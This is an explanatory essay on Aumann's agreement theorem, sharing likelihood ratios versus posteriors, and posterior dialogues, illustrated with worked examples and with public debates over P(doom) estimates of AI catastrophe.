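# Is exchanging probabilities enough to reach agreement? Aumann's theorem, dialogues of posteriors, and disputes about AI risk

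## Why might a likelihood ratio tell a listener more than a probability?

Bayesian reasoning treats a person's confidence in a claim as a probability and updates it by a fixed rule when evidence comes in. Two people who reason this way and disagree can share their probabilities. They can also share their likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly the evidence each has seen bears on the claim. An old piece of advice among enthusiasts for Bayesian reasoning is to share likelihood ratios rather than probabilities. But Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem and the results that followed it seem to show that sharing probabilities is enough to reach agreement.

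The choice between reporting a likelihood ratio and reporting a probability matters in the public argument over whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, because people in that argument mostly exchange probabilities, which they call P(doom), short for "probability of doom". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Within the week, the number was in a Los Angeles Times headline, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* reports figures of 0.1%, 10% and even 100%. Such a figure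 tells a listener the speaker's current probability, but not what it was before the speaker saw the evidence, or what evidence changed it.

### The odds form of Bayes' rule

A person's *prior* for a claim is the probability they give it before taking a piece of evidence into account, and their *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. The posterior after one piece of evidence becomes the prior for the next. The *odds* of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so 20% is odds of 1:4 and 50% is odds of 1:1. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged.

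Write $H$ for the claim and $E$ for the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the posterior for the claim and for its negation:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)},\qquad P(\lnot H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid \lnot H)\,P(\lnot H)}{P(E)}$$

Navarro (2023), in *A personal essay on Bayes factors*, compares two hypotheses by dividing one posterior by the other. Here the awkward term $P(E)$, the overall probability of the evidence, stands under both fractions and cancels:

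$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\lnot H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \lnot H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\lnot H)}$$

In words, posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times prior odds. (Navarro calls the ratio a Bayes factor.)

Suppose someone gives a claim a prior of 10%, which is odds of 1:9, and then sees evidence three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. This likelihood ratio of 3 triples the odds, not the probability, so the posterior odds are 3:9, or 1:3, and the posterior probability is 25%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 similar claims are true, and that the evidence appears for 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. It then appears for 60 true claims and 180 false ones, so a quarter of the claims with the evidence are true. The answer would be the same if the percentages were 6% and 2%, because only their ratio matters.

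Likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence can be multiplied together, provided the evidence does not overlap. *Should we be using Likelihood Ratios in everyday conversation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works through an invented case about whether minimum wages help low-skilled workers. Theoretical arguments against them get a ratio of 1:3, the abstract of an empirical paper 1.2:1 and a survey 5:1, which multiply to 2:1 in favour. This evidence moves a person who began at 50% to 67%, and another who began at 20% to 33%. The two agree completely about the evidence, but a listener could not tell that from their final probabilities alone.

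### The advice, and the reason for it

In the blog post *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk argue that a posterior mixes the speaker's evidence with the speaker's prior, while a listener already has a prior and usually wants only the evidence.

They illustrate this with two people discussing an acquaintance, Jack. One thinks Jack is amazing, and the other thinks he is good but not extraordinary. That second opinion could move the first person either way, depending on what it is based on. If the second person knows Jack well, the first should think less of Jack. But if the second person met Jack only briefly, was impressed, and held back because most people are not amazing, the first should think more of him.

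The table below uses the arithmetic of the last section to show how much the cases can differ. Three speakers each announce a posterior of 25%. The last column gives the posterior a listener should reach if they start at 10%, have no evidence yet and accept the speaker's likelihood ratio.

| Speaker's prior | Likelihood ratio of speaker's evidence | Speaker's posterior | Listener's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
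| 10% (1:9) | 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 25% (1:3) | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 50% (1:1) | 1/3 | 25% | about 4% |

The first speaker has evidence for the claim, the second has none, and the third has evidence against it. A listener who averages their own probability with the speaker's 25% raises it in every case, even though the third speaker's evidence should lower it.

Averaging probabilities can give the wrong answer even when people share a prior. If two people both start at odds of 1:9 and each finds independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, each arrives at 25%, so their average is also 25%. But combining their evidence multiplies the odds by 9, from 1:9 to 9:9, which is 50%. Salamon and Rayhawk make the same point with a possibly biased coin, where people at 65% and 39% should jointly reach 83%.

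Their major caveat is that ratios multiply like this only under *conditional independence*, meaning that once you know whether the claim is true, learning one person's evidence doesn't help you predict the other's. If both people in the example got their factor of 3 from the same report, it should be counted only once, and 25% was already the right answer. They warn that people who multiply overlapping evidence can push each other to beliefs far more extreme than their evidence warrants.

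A likelihood ratio also depends on the speaker's outlook more than the formula suggests. To say how probable the evidence would be if a claim were false, a speaker has to weigh the different ways it could be false. This isn't a problem for a coin that is either fair or biased in a known way, because each claim about the coin can be false in only one way. But the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe could be false because nobody builds very powerful systems or because the systems turn out to be safe, and the same evidence may be far more probable in one case than in the other. The ratio does leave out the speaker's prior for the claim as a whole, which is often the largest disagreement between two people, though not the only one.

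### The same advice in disputes about AI

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave similar advice in his response to a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the danger of building machines that surpass humans. The reviewer, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, had put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of human control at 2.6%. He multiplied five probabilities: a 90% chance that someone builds such machines, 30% that ordinary training fails to make them safe, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that nobody catches the danger and shuts the machines down, and 80% that they are then able to take over.

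Harms objected to many of the stages. He also objected to criticism of the book's authors for overconfidence, since the critic knew almost nothing of "the experiences and priors that led to those pessimistic posteriors". He wrote that it is better to discuss the ideas than to ask whether someone has the right posterior, and he detests the P(doom) meme partly for that reason. The odds form shows how two people can agree about the evidence and still reach very different posteriors. Suppose one starts at 80% and the other at 0.2%, and both see the same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 25. They finish at about 99% and 5%. Arguing over which of these numbers is absurd would not reveal their agreement about the evidence.

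Readers of that exchange concluded, in explicitly Bayesian terms, that people trying to work something out should compare likelihoods before posteriors. Some also objected that a gap as wide as 99% against 5% usually comes from a substantive disagreement, so comparing posteriors is a quick way to find where to look for it. That seems right, but people still need to discuss the disagreement after comparing posteriors.

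Others make a similar demand because they distrust the numbers themselves. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that if its two authors announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, a reader would ask to see the evidence, because "probabilities carry no authority by themselves". This argument goes further than Salamon and Rayhawk's because it also applies to likelihood ratios, which can be guesses too. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, likewise observes that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe and that experts often rely on best guesses instead.

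If the evidence is thin, the ratio can show listeners that a speaker's probability rests mostly on the prior. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* points out that evidence that fits both theories about equally well has a ratio near 1, so the prior dominates the posterior. A speaker who said "10%, and nothing I have seen moved me much" would be telling listeners that they have little to learn from the 10%. Exchanging such ratios would not bring anyone closer to agreement, but it would show that the disagreement comes mostly from their priors.

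Some of the confusion around P(doom) has nothing to do with priors, and likelihood ratios would not resolve it. *Stop talking about p(doom)* objects that the term covers several claims whose probabilities could be wildly different. Even one speaker can have two figures. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* gives its author's probability as 42.22% on an "inside view", from the arguments alone, and 17.42% all things considered. Misapplied ratios also mislead. The same author had earlier adjusted the inside view by "Bayes factors", and now thinks that method was completely wrong and understated the risk by more than a factor of ten.

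Sometimes, though, the claims are definite enough to conflict. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. Extinction within a decade would include a billion deaths by 2050, so Hubinger's figure and theirs cannot both be reasonable given the same information and prior. A listener cannot tell from the two numbers alone whether the information, the prior or both differ.

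### The challenge

Aumann's theorem and its successors concern ideal reasoners who share a prior. Roughly, such people cannot knowingly hold different posteriors, and under suitable conditions they reach a shared one by announcing their current posteriors in turn, without describing what they have seen. On this account, the table above is misleading because its listener does not know the speaker's prior. A listener who knows that the speaker began at 1:9 and hears "25%", or odds of 1:3, can divide 1:3 by 1:9 to recover the ratio of 3. Salamon and Rayhawk concede that a perfect Bayesian who knew both priors could work out from the two posteriors what each person must have observed. Their advice would then only save people some arithmetic.

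Decisions still require posteriors. Someone choosing whether to change careers because of AI risk needs to know how likely the catastrophe is, and a likelihood ratio alone cannot tell them. Posteriors can also be checked against outcomes. In the discussion under *Should we be using Likelihood Ratios in everyday conversation*, one participant held that people can calibrate a ratio just as they calibrate a probability, since a ratio is only a function of two probabilities. Another objected that if a forecaster gives five predictions 20% each, about one of the five should come true, and that no similar test exists for a ratio. The post itself proposes an indirect test, a game in which a player states a probability, sees a piece of evidence, states a ratio, and is scored on both the first probability and the posterior that the ratio implies. This would work for questions that resolve soon, but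 not for human extinction, which offers no such feedback on either probabilities or ratios.

So pointing out that posteriors contain priors is not enough to defend the advice. Its defenders must show either that real listeners lack something ideal listeners have, or that people should want more than agreement from an exchange.

### Three different questions

Much of the dispute depends on what an exchange of numbers is supposed to achieve.

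Aumann's theorem addresses whether two people end with the same probability. This is the least demanding test of agreement, since people can match by accident. The first and third speakers in the table both say 25%, though their evidence points in opposite directions.

Two people can agree on a probability that doesn't reflect everything they have seen. Their *pooled posterior* is the probability they would share if each told the other everything they had observed. In the earlier example, two people start at 10% and each finds separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Both move to 25%, so they agree before either has learned anything from the other, but their pooled posterior is 50%. Ideal reasoners who knew the set-up would hear "25%" and move to 50%. Ordinary people would more likely be satisfied that they agreed and stay at 25%.

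A likelihood ratio can also be more useful to a third party. Suppose two people agree on a probability of 50% and a newspaper prints it. A reader whose own prior was 1%, or odds of 1:99, cannot tell what to do with that figure. If the newspaper had instead reported that the pair's combined evidence was nine times as probable if the claim is true than if it is false, the reader could multiply the odds by nine to get 9:99, or about 8%. Most people who encounter a P(doom) are in this reader's position. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites a survey in which the quartiles of researchers' estimates for extinction or extreme disempowerment were 1%, 10% and 25%, and asks what a non-expert is supposed to do with them. The agreement theorems offer little direct help because they assume a shared prior, which newspaper readers don't have.

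## What does Aumann's agreement theorem prove?

The agreement results start from Aumann's four-page paper *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if they have seen quite different evidence. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence", because he thought it mathematically trivial once the definitions were in place. The proof takes only a few lines, and the strong assumptions are all in the definitions.

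### States, cells and posteriors

The model begins with a list of possible *states* of the world. Each state specifies everything relevant, including what each person has observed. A claim corresponds to the set of states in which it is true. Everyone starts with the same probability distribution over the states, called the *common prior*.

Each person also has an *information partition*, a division of the states into cells that don't overlap. The person learns which cell contains the true state but can't tell the states within that cell apart. In this model, a person knows something if it is true in every state in their cell. Nobody can know a falsehood, because the true state is always in their cell.

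Aumann's own example has four equally likely states, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and a claim that is true in $a$ and $d$. Call the two people Ann and Bob. Ann can tell whether the state is in $\{a,b\}$ or in $\{c,d\}$, and nothing more. Bob can tell only whether the state is $d$. A person's posterior for the claim $A$ is the share of their cell, measured by the prior, in which the claim is true:

$$P(A\mid \text{cell})=\frac{P(A\cap \text{cell})}{P(\text{cell})}$$

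| True state | Is the claim true? | Ann's cell | Ann's posterior | Bob's cell | Bob's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | yes | $\{a,b\}$ | 1/2 | $\{a,b,c\}$ | 1/3 |
| $b$ | no | $\{a,b\}$ | 1/2 | $\{a,b,c\}$ | 1/3 |
| $c$ | no | $\{c,d\}$ | 1/2 | $\{a,b,c\}$ | 1/3 |
| $d$ | yes | $\{c,d\}$ | 1/2 | $\{d\}$ | 1 |

Ann and Bob both know the whole table. Ann doesn't know what Bob has observed, but she knows what he could have observed in each state. Aumann argues that this assumption doesn't limit the theorem, because a full description of a state already includes how each person gets their information. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang 2022) shows how this works. If Ann is unsure whether Bob has seen a certain test result, the modeller splits each state into one in which he has and one in which he hasn't, and Ann can't tell the two apart. This can always be done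 formally, but the list of states then has to cover everything either person thinks the other might have seen, and the common prior has to give all of it a probability.

### Common knowledge

Something is *common knowledge* between Ann and Bob if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. This is much stronger than both of them knowing it. The philosopher John Collins illustrates the difference with an old puzzle in *How We Can Agree to Disagree*. Three children sit in a circle, all wearing red hats. Each can see the others' hats but not her own, which she knows is either red or white. A teacher asks each in turn whether she knows the colour of her hat, and each says no. The teacher then announces that at least one hat is red, which every child can already see, and asks again. The first two children say no, but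 the third says that hers is red.

Collins leaves the reasoning to the reader. After the announcement, the first child's "no" shows that she sees at least one red hat. If the third child's hat were white, the second child would have known that her own was red, but she didn't. So the third child's hat is red. The third child can reason this way only if she knows that the second knows that the first knows that some hat is red. Before the announcement she didn't know that, although all three children knew that some hat was red.

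Aumann found a way to identify common knowledge without checking an endless list of conditions one by one. At the true state, Ann can't rule out any other state in her cell. In each of those states, Bob couldn't rule out any state in his own cell, and so on. Liang pictures an ant that starts on the true state and can move, any number of times, to any state in the same cell of Ann's partition or of Bob's. The states it can reach form a set $M$, which is a cell of the *finest common coarsening* of the two partitions. That is the most detailed partition whose cells are made up of whole cells of Ann's and also of whole cells of Bob's. Something is common knowledge exactly when it is true in every state in $M$.

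Ann knows something if it holds throughout her cell, which is everywhere the ant can reach in one move. She knows that Bob knows it if it also holds throughout every cell of Bob's that overlaps hers, which the ant can reach in two moves. Each further "knows that" allows the ant one more move, and $M$ is everywhere it can reach in any number of moves.

### The proof

Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for $A$ is $q_1$ and Bob's is $q_2$. The set $M$ consists of whole cells of Ann's partition. Call them $M_1, M_2, \dots, M_n$. Because her posterior is common knowledge, it equals $q_1$ in every state in $M$, and so in every one of these cells:

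$$\frac{P(A\cap M_j)}{P(M_j)}=q_1 \quad\text{for every } j$$

Multiply both sides by $P(M_j)$:

$$P(A\cap M_j)=q_1\,P(M_j)$$

Now add these equations up over all of Ann's cells in $M$. The cells don't overlap and together they make up $M$, so

$$P(A\cap M)=q_1\,P(M), \quad\text{which means}\quad q_1=P(A\mid M)$$

The set $M$ also consists of whole cells of Bob's partition, so the same argument gives $q_2=P(A\mid M)$. Ann and Bob have the same prior $P$, and $M$ is the same set for both, so $q_1=q_2$.

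The proof uses the fact that the probability of the claim given $M$ is a weighted average of Ann's posteriors across her cells in $M$. If those posteriors are all the same number, the average is that number too. Bob's cells divide $M$ differently, but his posteriors must have the same weighted average.

The proof also shows that the shared number is $P(A\mid M)$, the probability an outsider with the same prior would give the claim if they knew only what is common knowledge between Ann and Bob. It doesn't reflect anything else Ann and Bob have privately observed. Collins quotes a summary of the theorem according to which common knowledge of posteriors "negates asymmetric evidence".

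The averaging step has a counterpart for decisions, which *Agreeing to Disagree* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997) illustrates with a story about two detectives. They trained at the same police school, so the same clues would lead them to the same arrest. They work on the same murder separately, and on the last night they tell each other only whom they plan to arrest. The generalised theorem implies that they will arrest the same person. It needs a principle like the one behind averages: if a detective would arrest the butler whatever the blood type of a stain, he should arrest him without having the stain tested.

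People who follow the same rule of thumb can have common knowledge of each other's decisions and still disagree. Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum devised a counterexample of this kind. Suppose there are three suspects, A, B and C, and detectives are taught to arrest nobody until they have ruled someone out, and then to arrest the remaining suspect who comes first in the alphabet. One detective has ruled out either B or C, so he will arrest A in both cases. His colleague knows only that he has ruled out one of the two, so she can't rule anyone out herself and will arrest nobody. Their plans differ even though both are common knowledge. This can't happen with probabilities if the detectives share a prior, because her probability is a weighted average of the ones he would assign in the two cases. If he would assign the same probability in both, she must assign it too.

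### Why it isn't enough to know each other's number

The table shows two people with a common prior who disagree. Suppose the true state is $a$. Ann's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Ann knows Bob's posterior, because she knows the state is $a$ or $b$ and his posterior is 1/3 in both. Bob knows Ann's posterior, because it is 1/2 in every state.

But Bob doesn't know that Ann knows his posterior. As far as he can tell, the state might be $c$, in which case Ann would know only that it was $c$ or $d$, and would think his posterior might be 1/3 or 1. Bob's cell connects $a$ to $c$, and Ann's connects $c$ to $d$, so $M$ contains all four states. The theorem requires Bob's posterior to be the same throughout $M$, but it is 1/3 across three-quarters of $M$ and 1 across the remaining quarter. Its average over $M$ is 1/2, which equals Ann's posterior, as it must.

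The example depends on neither of them speaking. If Bob said "1/3" aloud, Ann would hear a number she already knew, but it would become common knowledge that the state isn't $d$. As with the teacher's announcement, that would be enough to allow further inferences, and the two would agree once Ann had replied.

### What the theorem leaves out

Aumann's proof assumes common knowledge and doesn't explain how people come to have it. He suggests that if two people tell each other their posteriors and trust each other, the posteriors become common knowledge. But each person may revise their posterior after hearing the other's, and then the posteriors that are common knowledge are out of date.

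His closing example shows this. Two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each estimates the probability that the next toss will come up heads. Each has privately tossed the coin once, one getting heads and the other tails, so their posteriors are 2/3 and 1/3. If each knows that the other tossed only once, they can infer each other's result from these numbers, and both move to 1/2. Now suppose that each tossed four times, one getting three heads and the other getting one head, and that neither knows how many tosses the other made. Their posteriors are again 2/3 and 1/3. But someone who hears "2/3" can't tell whether it came from one toss or four, and Aumann writes that it isn't clear their revised posteriors would be equal. He expected them to keep exchanging revised numbers until they were equal, and later work on such dialogues explained how this happens.

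The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the shared probability is accurate. It equals $P(A\mid M)$, so if the common prior is badly wrong, both people can be badly wrong together. Even with a sensible prior, unlucky evidence can mislead them. Bonanno and Nehring describe two scientists who agree that the true law of nature is one of seven, and who start out 75% confident in a claim that is in fact false. Each runs a different experiment, and they exchange posteriors until they agree. By then they have correctly narrowed the seven laws down to two. The claim is true under the wrong law and false under the right one, and the prior favoured the wrong law by 7 to 2. Although neither scientist has made a mistake, they finish at 7/9, or about 78%, further from the truth than they began.

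### Can people ever have common knowledge?

A standard objection to common knowledge is that nobody ever completes the endless list of "she knows that he knows" that it requires. Liang describes a well-known case from the economist Ariel Rubinstein in which people demonstrably don't. Ann and Bob can communicate only by automatic email. If a certain fact holds, Ann's computer emails Bob's. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a small chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. If Ann's computer has sent two emails, she knows the fact and knows that Bob knows it. She can't tell whether her second email arrived, so she doesn't know that Bob knows that she knows that he knows. More emails lengthen the list but never complete it. However many get through, a chain of possibilities, each supposing that one earlier email was lost,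 still leads back to the state in which the fact is false.

Rubinstein used the case to show that the missing levels can matter a great deal. Ann and Bob each choose between a safe action and a risky one that pays off only if the fact holds and both take the risk. If the fact were common knowledge, both could reasonably take it. When they rely on the emails instead, and Ann plays safe if the fact is false, the only equilibrium is for both to play safe however many confirmations they exchange.

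People in the same room don't build common knowledge one confirmation at a time, though. Aumann's example is an event that happens in front of two people who can see each other, and a number spoken face to face is much like that. So the claim that common knowledge never occurs seems too strong. A weaker complaint is harder to dismiss, because Ann may wonder whether Bob was listening or meant what he said. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, cite critics who hold that real situations are often closer to "almost" common knowledge.

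Collins doesn't mind the endless list, but he thinks the theorem should concern belief rather than knowledge, because rational people are sometimes certain of things that are false. In his version, a person's cell contains the states they consider possible, which may not include the true one. He calls a state a *blindspot* for Bob if Bob would be certain it wasn't the true state even when it was.

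Collins then proves that common belief in posteriors also makes them equal, provided that each person's prior gives their own blindspots a probability of zero. If Ann and Bob share a prior, Ann must also give Bob's blindspots a probability of zero, but she has no reason to. She can coherently think that Bob might be wrong about something, even though he can't coherently think so about himself. Collins concludes that people who have beliefs about each other's beliefs can't coherently have equal priors, and that the theorem is valid but has "no teeth".

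His example has three states and a claim that is true only in state 1, which is the actual state. Ann thinks all three states are equally likely, so her posterior for the claim is 1/3. Bob is certain that the state isn't 3 and thinks the other two are equally likely, so his posterior is 1/2. Each of them would have the same posterior in every state, so both posteriors are common belief. They still disagree because Ann thinks Bob may have been wrong to rule out state 3.

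The truth requirement is a strong assumption. According to *Varieties of interpersonal compatibility of beliefs*, it means that everyone's beliefs are true and that this is common knowledge. Bonanno and Nehring show what happens to the common prior without it. Suppose one person is certain that an economist's name is spelled in a way that is actually wrong, and certain that everyone else spells it that way, while the economist knows the correct spelling. A common prior can fit both people's beliefs, but only if it gives the actual situation a probability of zero.

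The usual reply is to describe the evidence so that nobody can be wrong about it. Bob should update on "my instrument indicated that it isn't state 3" rather than on "it isn't state 3", and the list of states should include some in which the instrument is faulty. Ann's suspicion that Bob is mistaken then becomes ordinary uncertainty about how good his evidence is, and the two can share a prior. Collins anticipates this reply and answers that philosophers have never managed to derive how things are from how they seem. But a Bayesian doesn't need that derivation, only a prior that gives the probability of each reading in each state. A likelihood ratio compares exactly these probabilities. So the reply seems to work for ideal reasoners. It works less well for real people, who do become certain of falsehoods, and Collins is right that the theorem doesn't describe them when they do. His objection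 therefore mainly concerns the common prior, whose justification is a separate question.

### Almost common knowledge

If exact common knowledge is rare, Aumann's theorem matters in practice only if approximate common knowledge gives approximate agreement. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) makes this precise. A person *$p$-believes* something if they give it a probability of at least $p$. Ann's and Bob's posteriors are *common $p$-belief* if some event has occurred such that, whenever it occurs, both $p$-believe that it has occurred and both $p$-believe that the posteriors are what they are. The event might be that they both heard both numbers and took them seriously. If each is at least 95% sure of this whenever it happens, the numbers are common 95%-belief, even if neither person is certain. Aumann's theorem is the special case $p=1$, as Pacuit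 and Yang (2025) note in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*.

Monderer and Samet proved that posteriors that are common $p$-belief can differ by at most $2(1-p)$. Neeman (1996), in *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, halved this bound to $1-p$. If $p$ is 95%, Ann's and Bob's posteriors can therefore differ by at most 5 percentage points, rather than 10. Once $p$ falls to 50%, the older bound allows any disagreement, while Neeman's still limits it to 50 percentage points.

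His proof adapts Aumann's. Let $S_1$ be the set of states in which Ann $p$-believes that the event has occurred, and let $S_2$ be the same for Bob. These two sets take the place of $M$. Ann's posterior $r_1$ is constant across $S_1$, so by the averaging argument it equals $P(A\mid S_1)$, and likewise Bob's posterior $r_2$ equals $P(A\mid S_2)$. But $S_1$ and $S_2$ may now be different sets. All that Neeman can show is that their overlap makes up at least a share $p$ of each. Write $m$ for the probability of the claim within the overlap. In the rest of each set, which has a share of at most $1-p$, the claim might be always true or always false. So for both people

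$$p\,m\;\le\; r_i\;\le\; p\,m+(1-p)$$

Both posteriors lie in the same interval, and the interval is $1-p$ wide. If $p=1$, it shrinks to a single point.

Neeman also gives an example showing that the bound can't be improved. When $p$ is 95%, the example has three states with prior probabilities in the ratio 1:19:1, and the true state is 2. Ann knows only whether the state is 3, and Bob knows only whether it is 1. For the claim that the state is 1 or 2, Ann's posterior is 100% and Bob's is 19/20, or 95%. Each is 95% sure that the state is 2, and so 95% sure of the other's posterior.

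*Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited* (1996) shows that people can be nearly certain of a fact, nearly certain that the others are nearly certain of it, and so on at every level, without having common $p$-belief in it for any $p$ above 1/2. Rubinstein's emails don't produce common $p$-belief for any $p$ above 1/2 either, because whoever has sent an email and heard nothing back should think it slightly more likely than not that the email got lost rather than the reply. This is as true of the hundredth email as of the first. One public conversation that both people are fairly sure they followed gets them closer to common knowledge than any number of private confirmations.

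Pawlowitsch and colleagues measure the shortfall differently, with two numbers. Posteriors are $(\delta,\varepsilon)$-common knowledge on an event if each person can recognise the event with an error of at most a fraction $\delta$ of its probability, and if the posteriors have their stated values in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it. As long as $3\delta+2\varepsilon\le 1$, the posteriors can differ by at most

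$$\frac{2\delta+\varepsilon}{1+\delta}$$

If both fractions are 2%, this comes to about 6 percentage points. When both fractions are small, the posteriors are also close to common knowledge by a slightly weaker version of Monderer and Samet's standard, so mostly the same cases count as near misses under both approaches. But the newer result also covers models with a continuous range of states, and it doesn't require anyone to state an exact figure. If it is common knowledge only that Ann's posterior lies in one range and Bob's in another, the ranges must overlap. For example, two people with a common prior could not have common knowledge that one's posterior is below 5% and the other's is above 20%.

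These results mostly answer the objection that common knowledge is unattainable, but they all still assume an exactly common prior. They also limit disagreement in percentage points, which makes them weak for improbable claims. In Neeman's example, if the claim is instead that the state is 3, Ann gives it 0% and Bob gives it 5%, and these probabilities are again common 95%-belief. The figures of 0.1% and 10% that people quote for P(doom) are too far apart to satisfy the bound for common 95%-belief, but 0.1% and 5% satisfy it, even though their odds differ by a factor of more than 50.

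## How does announcing probabilities in turn lead to agreement?

Aumann expected that two people who kept exchanging revised posteriors would end up with the same one, but he didn't prove it. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis came across his paper in 1977 as economics students. In *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023), they recall that neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe it at first. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982), they proved that if two people share a prior and have finite information partitions, they will reach the same posterior by announcing their posteriors back and forth and revising them. This exchange is called a *posterior dialogue*, and the number at which it stops is the *dialogue consensus*.

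### The procedure

Ann and Bob take turns, and each turn has the same three steps:

1. The speaker announces their current posterior for the claim.
2. The listener works out in which states the speaker would have announced a different number, and discards those states.
3. The listener recomputes their own posterior from the states that remain in their cell, and speaks next.

In symbols, write $B(\omega)$ for Bob's cell in state $\omega$ and $a(\omega)$ for the posterior Ann would announce in that state. After she speaks, his cell shrinks to

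$$B'(\omega)=B(\omega)\cap\{\omega' : a(\omega')=a(\omega)\}$$

The second step is the demanding one because Bob has to know what Ann would have said in every state he considers possible, which requires knowing her partition as well as the prior. He also has to trust her. Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet assume in *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors* (2022) that people report truthfully, and argue that people who aren't competing have good reason to. If Ann misreports her posterior, Bob will base his replies on the false report, and she will learn the wrong things from them.

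A public list can track the states that are consistent with everything said so far. The list starts with every state, and each announcement removes the states in which the speaker would have said something else. An outsider who knew the prior and both partitions could keep the same list from the announcements alone. It is always common knowledge that the true state is on the list.

### A dialogue with nine states

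Liang gives an example with nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. The claim is true only in states 3 and 4. Ann can tell whether the state is in $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{4,5,6\}$ or $\{7,8,9\}$. Bob can tell whether it is in $\{1,2,3,4\}$, $\{5,6,7,8\}$ or $\{9\}$. The true state is 1, so the claim is false, though neither knows that. If Ann speaks first, the dialogue runs as follows.

| Speaker | Announcement | States it removes from the public list | States left |
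|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob | 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Ann | 1/3 | 4, where she would now have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob | 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Bob learns nothing about the world from Ann's first announcement. He already knew that the state was between 1 and 4, so he knew that her cell was $\{1,2,3\}$ or $\{4,5,6\}$, and she would say 1/3 in either case. Ann also learns nothing from Bob's reply, because all three states in her cell belong to $\{1,2,3,4\}$ and she could have predicted that he would say 1/2.

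But Bob's reply changes what he can learn from Ann's next announcement. If the state had been 4, Ann would have started with the cell $\{4,5,6\}$, and on hearing "1/2" she would have ruled out 5 and 6 and become certain of the claim. Instead, she learns nothing about the state from his reply and repeats "1/3", so Bob learns that the state isn't 4. He is left with 1, 2 and 3, and his posterior falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

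The procedure leads to agreement in the other states too. In state 4, Ann's second announcement would be 1, and Bob would then say 1 as well. In states 5 and 6, Ann would say 1/3, Bob would say 0, and Ann would then say 0 too. In states 7, 8 and 9, both would say 0 from the start. In state 3, the conversation would be the same as in state 1, so they would agree on 1/3 even though the claim is true.

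In Liang's version, the two people announce their probabilities at the same time rather than in turn. The person who starts at 1/2 announces 1/2 twice before dropping to 1/3, so a listener would hear the two disagree, repeat the same probabilities, and then agree.

### Why the dialogue has to stop

*Rational Dialogs* (Polemarchakis 2016) gives a short argument for why this always works, which can be restated using the public list. Suppose that Bob has spoken, and that Ann then makes an announcement that removes nothing from the list. She would have said the same number in every state on it. Bob would also have given his last answer in every state on the list, because his announcement removed all the other states and the list has not changed since. So both posteriors are constant across the list. By the averaging step in Aumann's proof, both must equal the probability of the claim given the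 list, so they equal each other.

It follows that while two people still disagree, every announcement after the first must rule something out. What a speaker says depends only on their cell, so each of these announcements rules out at least one of the speaker's remaining cells. Since there are finitely many cells, the disagreement must eventually end. According to Liang, this takes fewer than $n_1+n_2$ steps, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of cells in the two partitions. Two people with a hundred cells each would need fewer than 200 steps.

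The argument requires finite partitions. Crescenzi's *Learning to agree over large state spaces* (2022) describes three people trying to identify a number that could be any whole number. In each round they say only whether they know it yet. The number is 4, and although each round rules out some possibility, all three keep answering that they don't know through one infinite sequence of rounds and then a second. One of them can work out the answer and tell the others only after that. Crescenzi says practicality isn't the aim. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* assumes a finite set of states on the grounds that no physically realistic agent can have more than finitely many possible experiences. That seems a fair reply, though a finite number can still be far too large for a conversation.

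The consensus reached through dialogue can also depend on who speaks first. Polemarchakis gives an example with a grid of six equally likely cells, in which Ann knows the true cell's row and Bob knows its column. The version below fills in one number that he leaves open. Each entry is the probability of the claim given that cell, and the true cell is at the top left.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
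|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

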